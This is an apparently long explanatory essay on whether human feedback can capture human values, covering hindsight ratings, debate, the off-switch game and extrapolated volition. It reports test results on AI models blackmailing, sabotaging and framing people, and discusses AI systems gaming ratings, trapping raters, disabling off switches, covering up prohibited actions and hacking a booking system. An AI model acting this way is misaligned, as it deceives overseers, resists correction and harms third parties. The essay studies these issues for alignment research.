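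The man who asked about one beer on Friday would rate the replies differently on Sunday. With hindsight feedback, the system saves his conversation and asks him to rate the replies only after he knows how the weekend went. The developers then train on these later ratings. He would give a lower rating to a reply that cheered him up on Friday but helped him start drinking again, even if nobody had foreseen the harm.

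Rating advice in hindsight mainly addresses the problem that ratings usually count only short-term results. It also gives the rater information he didn't have on Friday, so his feedback leaves less undetermined. Luck remains a problem in single cases, because he might have one beer, go home and wrongly conclude that the advice was sound. Much of the luck would average out over thousands of users, but a rating given after ten days would still miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

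Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Kaiqu Liang and colleagues developed hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. This avoids the delay but makes the rating depend on the simulation. If the simulation leaves out the same harm that the rater would have overlooked, the rating will be no better.

Asking for ratings in hindsight may make the problem of changing values worse. By Sunday the advice has had two days to affect the man who rates it. If he starts drinking again and comes to think that quitting was silly, he may rate the Friday reply highly, and training would then reward the reply partly for changing his mind. An immediate rating can't account for the later harm, but it gives the advice less time to change his mind before he rates it.

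### Teaching principles and the reasons for them

All the methods described so far improve judgements of particular answers or actions. Developers can also train a model on written principles and on explanations of why some actions are better than others, hoping it will apply them in situations where nobody has rated its behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on misconduct such as the blackmail that had worried Leike in 2025.

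The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers believe that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

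They then generated the training answers with extra instructions that encouraged open reasoning about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it more often explained why. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A very different dataset contains conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the AI has no chance to misbehave. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases lowered the misconduct score on the tests but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits, so it could make misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it.

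Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate was part of the evidence that convinced Leike, but Anthropic had trained that model on test-like dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

The advice format alone explains little of the benefit. In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers skipped this stage, the misconduct rate was 19%, close to the 22% Claude Sonnet 4 had started with. So the same model could produce much better training data when it compared a draft with a written standard. This is encouraging for using AI to help improve feedback, as long as the standard is good.

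In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted when they followed such training with reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Reasons can distinguish two models that behave alike for different motives, which ratings of behaviour alone cannot do, so this method is the most direct attempt to settle what feedback leaves undetermined. Principles can also rule out a means, such as blackmail, regardless of its result. They do not change when users' tastes shift, which protects against some influence, but people must still decide when the text is out of date. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. To prevent this, they say, developers also need rewards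 consistent with the constitution.

Seven months later, the same company's interpretability team was more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

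The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the result of trying many datasets and keeping those whose effects generalised, so it shows that good generalisation is possible but not that it is usual. Chen and colleagues also found repairs that generalised, for ten faults that benchmarks could already measure. Lindsey's remark comes from a statement of research priorities, not an experiment, but it describes a longer and more varied record. For a developer about to release a model, that record is the better guide to the effects of an untested kind of training.

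### The judgement that remains

All these methods still rely on someone's judgement. A rater decides whether the fault a critic found is serious, a judge decides who won a debate, and someone writes the constitution. If those people consistently err in the same direction, more feedback will reproduce the error.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this objection on debate. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had two AI debaters accuse different suspects. In most versions, one debater exploited the influence of early information, argued from a fallacy, used impressive jargon or wrote more. These tricks supported the true accusation in half of these versions and the false one in the other half. Each of 369 participants read one debate and judged who the culprit was.

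The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four tricks appeared to help, though the study was too small to confirm any of them separately. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and they told the debaters which tricks to use. The study therefore shows that people can be swayed this way, but it did not measure how often trained debaters would discover the tricks themselves.

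People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the order, but the order never varied within a story, so the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier.

Defenders of improved feedback reply that small, checkable judgements are less biased than large ones. Style can sway a judge who has to decide which suspect seems guilty, but it is less likely to sway one who has to decide whether the mud on a shoe matches the mud in the garden. The detective study gives this some support. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nobody assigned them to look at physical evidence, so careful readers may have been more likely both to mention it and to find the culprit.

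Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could work through a checklist of evidence, logic and replies before deciding, as some courts have tried. They note that such measures have made different judges' decisions more alike. Training data needs more than agreement, though, because judges who share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

Errors in small judgements also compound. Suppose a task has 50 parts and a checker misjudges each part 2% of the time. The chance of judging all 50 correctly is only 36%. If three people check each part and the majority decides, the chance rises to 94%, provided their mistakes are independent. But if everyone makes the same mistake on 1% of parts, adding more checkers cannot raise the chance above about 60%. Splitting a task makes repeated checking practical, which deals well with random mistakes, but shared mistakes need another remedy.

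A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and complex that its opponent can detect that something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A newer form of debate, in which one model argues and the other estimates how likely its claims are to be true, is designed to reduce the problem.

The reply is therefore strongest for mathematics, code and questions of fact, where small judgements can be checked against something other than opinion. It is weaker for advice to the man at the bar, because people can verify each fact about relapse and still share a bias in how they weigh his recovery against his company. Chen and colleagues count scalable oversight itself among the tasks that are hard to supervise, so research on better feedback is open to the same kind of error it is meant to correct.

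## The view that approval is the wrong target

Critics, debates and later ratings all make people's approval a better guide, but developers still train the AI to earn that approval. Some researchers object to this because they think an AI could predict approval perfectly, do whatever earned the most of it, and still be disastrous. They think developers should give the AI a different target, but disagree about what it should be.

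### Errors that a good learner copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Unlike random mistakes, these errors are part of the pattern a reward model learns, so a model that learns the ratings accurately will still misrepresent what people prefer. A more capable model copies the errors more exactly.

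Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers and hold false beliefs about the subject of 50 of them. A model that always tells the truth gets good marks on 950, but a model that says what the raters believe gets good marks on all 1,000. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that saying what raters believe is about as easy for a network to learn as telling the truth, because the network already has to represent people's beliefs to predict how they will respond. Training will therefore tend to replace honesty with telling people what they think is true.

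That argument uses a simplified system whose values start from nothing. The same essay acknowledges that today's language models probably owe much of their niceness to human writing. It also argues that scalable oversight probably won't be enough, because a cleverer AI could build a more detailed model of the raters and predict their remaining mistakes.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI can get a high rating by doing well, but also by deceiving the raters or replacing them with something else that gives the ratings. He concluded that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them.

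### Why biased ratings might be lethal

After rereading the list, Eli Tyre asked John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, why biased ratings would be lethal. In their exchange, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre accepts that a reward model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose something there, but he asks why a small error in a predictable direction would be catastrophic.

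Wentworth answered that a small error would be fine if the reward model were roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong about some situations. Even in daily life, people's reports of how happy they are during an activity poorly match what they predicted and what they later remember. Queues might take up 95% of Wentworth's day at a theme park but only 30% of his memory of it. A park that maximised next-day ratings would have little reason to shorten the queues. A commenter added that when asked how much to spend to save one child from leukaemia, most people will say there is no limit. An AI that took this answer literally could spend everything on the first child.

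Tyre then asked whether a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations might teach an AI a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth, like Dragan, thought the AI would understand happiness even without labelled examples, but that training on ratings would not make the AI pursue it. Whenever happiness and ratings differ during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward. After training, the AI may also gain new ways to affect the ratings, such as locking the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button.

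Tyre objected that training would surely punish an AI for anything like trapping its raters. Wentworth replied that an AI trained in a simulation could learn that real people are watching and will mark it down for trapping simulated raters. Outside the simulation, trapping the real raters would produce excellent ratings, so the same goal would lead the AI to trap them. The AI would not need to have planned this in advance or deceived anyone.

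Tyre's best counterargument was that an AI might acquire a simple aversion to hurting people early in training, before it had any detailed model of how ratings work, and keep it. Wentworth thought a generally intelligent AI would rely mostly on searching for plans, and less on ingrained habits than people do. Tyre pointed out that GPT-4 was already fairly general and seemed closer to a collection of habits. He ended by calling the argument a good guess about superintelligence, but he expected things to turn out strangely in ways he had not predicted.

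Yudkowsky's point about raters describes what happens if an AI optimises hard for ratings. As Wentworth says, it does not show that training on ratings produces such an AI, so optimists can accept it and still expect current training to produce a model that cares about more than its score. The good results from teaching Claude reasons give them some support, but those results come from models that people could still check, while Wentworth worries about what an AI does when it can control the checking.

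Both agreed that the problem would mostly disappear if raters knew everything, since high ratings and good results would then coincide. Better oversight is therefore worth having even if approval is the wrong target. Wentworth added that even with such ratings, the AI could still have learned to want either happy people or ratings indicating that people were happy.

### Treating approval as evidence

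Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues would have the AI treat approval as evidence about its goal. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one payoff, which is how much the person values the outcome. The machine is uncertain what the person values and learns about it from what the person says and does. Ordinary RLHF would count a thumbs up from the man at the bar as success. A machine playing an assistance game would weigh it against his three weeks without drinking and whatever it knew about how people rate advice when they are tempted.

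Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this idea to ask when a machine would let someone turn it off. Russell was a co-author. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let the person stop it. Suppose it gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The expected values are:

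- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Stopping: 0
- Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Deferring is the machine's best option because the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The machine keeps its off switch because it learns about its own goal from the person's decision, so no one has to programme it to obey.

Real judges make mistakes, and if the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. At a 20% error rate that is 3.2, which is still better than acting or stopping. Above about 43%, deferring is worse than stopping, and at 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, it is worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive than it is under this flat error rate.

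"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person always chooses correctly, a machine that defers to them never does worse than one that acts without asking or switches itself off. Deferring is strictly better when the machine thinks its plan could be good or bad. But a machine that takes its reward function for granted has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. This matters for RLHF, which usually trains the policy against a fixed reward model, if the resulting system goes on to pursue that reward as a goal.

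### When the machine is confident

The machine has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of what the person wants. With the same plan and a judge who is right 80% of the time, a machine that gives the plan a 95% chance of being good expects 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from deferring, so it acts without asking. With that judge, deferring is best only when the machine puts the plan's chance of being good between 33% and 89%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A machine that is very sure what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let that person switch it off, while one that is very unsure asks so often that it becomes useless.

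Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some loss of deference is right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch. They also note that a machine with nothing left to learn about a person's values may still have reason to listen, because the person may know a fact that the machine lacks.

Unjustified confidence is harder to deal with. If the plan in the example has a 60% chance of being good but the machine believes the chance is 95%, it acts and gets −2 on average, instead of the 3.2 it would have averaged by asking. The researchers argue that designers must represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They found that adding uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports does more harm when the machine has more actions to choose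 from. They also warn that in their game, the machine can learn only from the switch. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

The machine's uncertainty can be accurate only if it has an accurate model of how people's choices relate to their values. If it treats a systematic mistake as a preference, more evidence will make it more confident without correcting the error. Yudkowsky's argument about raters therefore applies to assistance games too, and proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors make that argument harder to answer. Assistance games still improve on maximising a fixed score, because they give the machine a reason to accept correction while it remains uncertain about people's values.

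### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky had proposed his own target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), long before his 2022 list. In the paper's example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for this sense in which Fred wants box B.

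Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. An AI serving all of humanity would also have to predict how people would change by growing and arguing together, and would act only where their extrapolated wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* notes that almost everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

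Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a mild, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the process to be cautious about approving actions and quick to heed objections. An extrapolation is at a short distance if the person would readily accept it after an explanation, and at a long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. The man at the bar might accept within a minute that he wants to stay sober, which is a short distance, but a vastly changed version of him might value something he cannot understand. The AI should give that distant self's warnings much more weight than its demands.

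Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for moral progress. People in earlier centuries accepted slavery, and people now may accept things that their descendants will find horrifying. An AI that locked in what people approve of now would make those mistakes permanent. He thought of extrapolation as a starting point that could replace itself if people would want something else after thinking more clearly.

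Nobody knows how to build this. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky himself says it is far out of reach for a first attempt at advanced AI, and Arbital suggests it for a project's second attempt. The proposal describes what success might mean but offers no training method that could replace RLHF today.

### Who decides what the ideal person wants?

An AI that acts on what people would want can overrule what they say they want. Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously when one person does it to another. He thinks a friend should let the matter rest if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. But he thinks a very powerful AI needs different rules. In his view, a genie that warned someone about a fatal wish and then granted it when they insisted would not be helping them.

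Defenders add that most people want to run their own lives, so the extrapolation should include that wish. Yudkowsky hoped people's volition would choose a few background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. This is a good reply if the extrapolation is accurate. But the person affected could not tell an accurate extrapolation from a mistaken one, because in either case a machine would be telling him that he does not really want what he is asking for.

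Another objection is that somebody has to design the extrapolation and decide whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes giving equal weight to everyone now alive, as a simple rule that people could agree on without fighting over the AI. A critic in the discussion below the entry lists alternatives, including weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. The critic also points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so the rule seems poorly suited to preventing conflict over the AI. Arbital later added a veto, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, that could block the result but not rewrite it.

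Small design choices can have enormous effects. One suggestion was to let representatives of people's extrapolated wishes bargain and, if they failed to agree, to let a randomly chosen person's wishes decide everything. Suppose 1% of people would prefer to make everyone else suffer, and that for the others this would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. The lottery would then be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. They would do better to give the 1% almost everything in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, and said it was more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

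Yudkowsky considered adding a human check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted future and either approve it or stop it. But someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have stopped it because of interracial marriage. Without any check, though, a programming mistake could go unnoticed until it was too late.

### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Knowing more may change what people want without revealing what they wanted all along. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who hopes to have good hunting and become chief, with a computer scientist curious about the behaviour of a mathematical game. If an AI gave the hunter the scientist's knowledge, he might come to share the scientist's curiosity, but it is far from clear that he wanted this before. Different lessons, or the same lessons in a different order, might have led him to want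 something else. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* objects that extrapolating values relies on strong assumptions about convergence and could produce values that people today would find alien.

Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would converge. Where they diverge, the AI should leave options open for people to decide. If the process proves too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. According to Arbital, an extrapolation that found no agreement even on avoiding extinction would probably be badly designed.

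These safeguards would make divergence less dangerous, but they would also make the target less informative. If people agreed on little beyond survival and freedom from torture, the extrapolation would give an assistant little guidance on how to advise someone whose friends are at a bar. And if designers apply Arbital's test for a bad design by rejecting every version whose answers surprise them, their own present views will shape the result, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

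### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A tutor, a shopping tool and a general assistant would each follow different standards. This target is more modest because no single AI would have to work out what is best for humanity.

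The paper argues that RLHF already works partly this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom report what they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, and the paper objects to treating that evidence as the goal. It gives the example of a language model that could write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would like one, but a system that satisfied the majority would ignore the copyright holders, who might reasonably expect a veto.

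For a general assistant, the paper suggests asking what a good human assistant would do. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the person values and does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It helps the person decide, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and considers other people's interests. An assistant could do its job well without the approval of the man at the bar if it told him plainly how one beer might affect his recovery, perhaps suggested other company for the evening, and left the decision to him.

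This avoids much of the paternalism in extrapolated volition, since the assistant does not act on the wishes of an imagined wiser person. It is still difficult to decide who sets the ideal. The paper acknowledges that many accepted norms are bad, and raters who do not notice a kind of discrimination will teach an AI to overlook it. The paper's answer is that developers need not follow a simple majority and could give more say to the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know most about it. That seems fairer than averaging everyone's ratings, but someone still has to decide who is affected and how much more their judgement should count.

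The argument from biased raters also applies here, because the paper proposes training assistants on human judgements of good assistance. It suggests that formal systems for reasoning about duties and arguments could help check an AI's conclusions, but notes that people would have to judge those systems too. A better target helps most when raters understand what happened but would otherwise have judged it by the wrong standard, and less when they have been deceived about what happened.

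### One person with several wants

All these proposals become harder to state if a person does not want one consistent thing. *The self-unalignment problem*, which sets out ideas by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, models a person as parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with some process that turns the parts' wishes into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce from the parts' wishes.

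Each reading can go wrong. If someone asks an AI to make them more productive at work, and it serves only that request, it might make them care less about friends, family and art, because these compete with work. If someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner, an AI that consulted the parts of the person and reasoned on their behalf might conclude that the person secretly wants to break up, and book somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

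Kulveit applies the same idea to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which in 2023 told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, which the chatbot gave him, so whether it served him well depends on which of these aims one counts.

Kulveit argues that letting people choose among their own conflicting wishes only moves the conflict up a level, because they may hold several stable combinations of wishes and views about those wishes. Giving each part of a person more time and intelligence might not help either, since the parts whose goals are easier to calculate could gain an advantage in the bargaining. He thinks extrapolated volition at least addresses the right problem, but calls it far from a definition that an engineer could use.

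Arbital's practical reply uses the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but a friend could still help by letting the person choose and making sure the pizza is not poisonous. A commenter on Kulveit's post similarly suggests that an AI should do what people ask and avoid causing damage. Another commenter answers that people also disagree about what counts as damage, such as whether some kinds of surgery harm a body or improve it.

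The reply works well when the AI can provide options and step back, but less well when it gives advice, because what an adviser mentions first, and how warmly, can strengthen one of a person's competing desires over another. The man at the bar wants company but also wants to stay sober, and even an assistant that leaves the decision to him has to choose how to describe the evening.

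## Whether values can be recovered from feedback

The three views differ first on how much feedback can reveal. Those who reject approval as a target think some errors will remain however much feedback developers collect, and the mathematics supports them on that narrow point. The views still differ on how much developers can correct by using what they know about people from other sources.

### Random and systematic errors

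Adding more raters cancels out independent mistakes but not systematic errors, which lean the same way each time. For example, suppose the worse of two answers repeats a popular myth, so each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing the better one. A majority of 11 raters will then be right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

Random errors have a small effect too. If a fifth of all votes are random, a true lead of 1 point in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks to about 0.78, but the better answer stays ahead.

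Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put the difference into a formula. An AI learns over K rounds, and in each round M sources, which may be people or other models, compare its attempt with a reference attempt. Each source's chance of preferring one attempt may differ from an ideal judge's by at most ω, added up over all the rounds. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the AI's total shortfall against the best policy is

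√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 rounds, the first term falls from 100 with one source to 10 with 100 sources. But if ω is 50, which is an average lean of half a percentage point per round, the second term stays at 50 however many sources the developers add. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on ω. They also show that a method which pools the labels and treats them as unbiased can have a shortfall of up to about ω√K, or 5,000 in this example.

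Real raters' errors don't look purely random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two widely used datasets and found that one annotator had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Such scatter could average out, but the inconsistency also leaned in particular directions. Removing only the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on nearly one prompt in five. Dropping any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so this figure shows how much the labels depend on which raters are counted, not how many labels were wrong.

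*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 90% of the papers it surveyed treat values as measurable, although most do not define them. Only 29 of 94 sampled papers reported how many raters they used, and the number was usually below 100. A few dozen people hired through the same channel may well make the same mistakes.

### Several sets of values fit the same behaviour

Averaging cannot remove systematic errors because nothing in the ratings marks them as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that a person's values cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the person's values, and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and turns those values into behaviour π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has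 to work out both p and R, which is like learning that two numbers add up to 10 and trying to work out the first.

The man at the bar gives a thumbs up to the reply that lets him drink and a thumbs down to the one that tells him to stay at home. At least three accounts fit:

- He values the drink more than his sobriety, and rates the replies accordingly. Call these values R.
- He has the opposite values, −R, and always rates against them.
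- He has no values that bear on the matter, and follows a fixed rule of rewarding warm messages.

The second account works because two reversals cancel out. The planner −p does with any values what p would do with the opposite values, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further rating can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour if the planner could be anything. Whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half of the worst possible loss.

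When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account that predicts a person's behaviour needs a program about as long as the shortest description of that behaviour, and the account with a fixed rule and no values needs hardly anything more. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They conclude that the realistic account is probably longer than the absurd ones.

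This last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. The shortest description of how someone behaves might even include their values, just as the shortest description of how the planets move includes the law of gravity. Simplicity still wouldn't identify the right values, because reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the description. For example, simplicity cannot distinguish a mother who loves her children from one who hates them and always acts against her hatred.

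RLHF avoids the problem by assuming a particular planner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people tend to choose what they value more, with random slips. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that if this is true and raters see everything that happens, their comparisons determine how much they value each course of events, apart from an added constant. Developers can test part of the assumption. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. But developers cannot use ratings to test whether people's choices follow their values, because the reversed account predicts the same percentages.

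### What knowledge of people can add

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that learning values is hopeless. People work out one another's wishes and weaknesses every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and examines which added assumptions would make the task feasible. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the strangest accounts, such as the one in which the man rates against his wishes in every conversation.

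An AI with a good model of human weakness can also learn from people's mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that an AI with the right model of people's biases learns more from irrational behaviour, but that one that wrongly treats people as rational can end up with a worse estimate of their goals than it started with. Suppose the man walks home by a longer route that avoids the bar. An AI that thought he was perfectly rational might conclude that he likes the walk, while one that knew about temptation would take the detour as good evidence that he wants to stay sober.

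A person's values are also evidence of what else they value. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that values have a rational structure from which an AI could infer wishes that people never show in their behaviour. If the man wants to keep his job and knows that drinking would make him lose it, the AI has a reason to think he values sobriety, even before he rates anything.

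The assumptions may be easy to supply. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that it might be enough to tell an AI to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of such research. This gives optimists a strong reply to the theorem, which describes a learner that has no information about people except someone's behaviour.

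The reply is less convincing where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Brain science might not settle such cases. In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a rule for reading preferences and biases from it.

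Some biases are also hard to detect even when everyone agrees that they are biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who learn by trial and error. For example, someone might try two exercise plans, one of which gives a good day 80% of the time and the other 60%. If they overlook a quarter of the good days, the plans seem to work 60% and 45% of the time. They would then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose plans really did work 60% and 45% of the time, and an AI that saw only their choices could only guess which of the two it was dealing with.

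Deliberate experiments can reveal some biases. Someone with confirmation bias discounts evidence against what they already believe. If the AI makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up and a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues show how to calculate a number of failures that is enough to tell the two apart. The test would not work on the person who overlooks good days, because they notice every failure, as an unbiased person would. The test also requires spoiling people's results on purpose, which many users would refuse to allow.

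### When raters want different things

So far the ratings have come from one person. A reward model usually pools ratings from many people, and it can get the group's values wrong even if each person rates perfectly.

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from answer A compared with answer B, 40% lose 5, and each votes for the answer that is better for them. A wins 60% of the votes, so the fitted reward puts it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, even though its average benefit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4. The votes would be the same if the minority lost 0.1 or 500, so no analysis of them could recover the −1.4. The fitted reward therefore measures how many people prefer an answer rather than how much good it does them. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would not call A's win an error, and weighing one person's loss against another's gain is contentious.

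Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a scheme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly and badly harms the students who need the money. Income is "hidden context" because it affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model.

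When raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the usual way of fitting a reward model to their choices provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Voters can manipulate this rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers B, A, C and another 40 rank them A, B, C. B wins 60% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 80%, while A averages 70%. If the 40 pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 60% and A wins. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users with strong political views might.

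Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. On a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which of the two each rater had judged. Penalising answers with a wide range greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured replies to jailbreak prompts. In the example with answers A and B, developers could see from a wide range that users are split, but not that one side stands to lose five times as much as the other stands to gain.

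Votes reveal a little about the strength of preferences if people are less consistent when less is at stake. If each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 1 from A vote for it 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 vote for it less than 1% of the time. A then gets only 44% of the votes, and the fitted reward correctly ranks B higher. But if 70% gained and 30% lost, A would get 51% of the votes despite an average benefit of −0.8, because each person can cast only one vote against A, however much they stand to lose.

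Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used voting theory to calculate how much benefit users can lose when a policy is learned from their comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit any policy could give users, divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. Benefit is measured from 0 to 1, and s is how sharply users' choices depend on differences in benefit. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2. When s is 5, the bound is about 2.5, so every method would give some population at most 40% of the average benefit available, even with unlimited users.

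RLHF's distortion can be much worse, growing exponentially with s when training has to keep the policy near its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other permitted policy. It achieves the best possible guarantee, a distortion of about s/2, but would still choose A in the original example, where 60% of users always vote for A. These figures are worst cases, and distortion may be lower for most populations. In this model, developers could also avoid the problem by collecting many repeated comparisons from each user and analysing each user's data separately, though that would cost far more than asking each person once.

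### When raters do not see what happened

Dragan gives an example in which the user's values are clear. The user asks an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs up. She would have objected if she had known about the other diner, but her feedback rewards the AI for taking that person's table.

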